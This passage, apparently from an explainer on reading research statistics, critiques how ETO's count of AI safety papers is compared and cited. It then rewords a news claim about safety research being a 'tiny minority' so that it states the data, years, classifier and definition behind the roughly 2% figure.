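The comparison group matters too. ETO's total includes a huge amount of applied work, such as articles on AI in medicine, which may attract fewer citations than core machine learning research. Comparing safety papers with other papers from the same conference and year would remove much of this problem, along with the effect of paper age. Reporting the median or the share of papers in the most-cited tenth would also help, since a few famous papers can dominate an average.

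Even a careful comparison wouldn't show that the cited work made any system safer. Many citations are only passing mentions in an introduction. Weighting by citations is also nearly useless for the argument about neglect, because most citations to a paper come from people working on similar problems. A topic that hardly anyone studies will have few papers and few people to cite them, so the weighting would make it look even less important.

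### Wording a finding

ETO's data gives very little support to DailyAI's claim that safety research "occupies but a tiny minority of the industry's research focus". The articles came from universities and every other kind of organisation, so they don't describe "the industry", and a share of papers doesn't measure anyone's focus.

A better sentence about the same figure would be: "ETO's classifier labelled about 2% of English-language AI articles from 2017 to 2022 as safety research, under a broad definition that includes work on bias and explainability." This gives the papers, the years, the method and the definition, without implying that the classifier's labels are certain. It leaves out "only", which would add a judgement that the data can't support. A writer who thinks 2% is too low can add a second sentence giving the share they would want and why.
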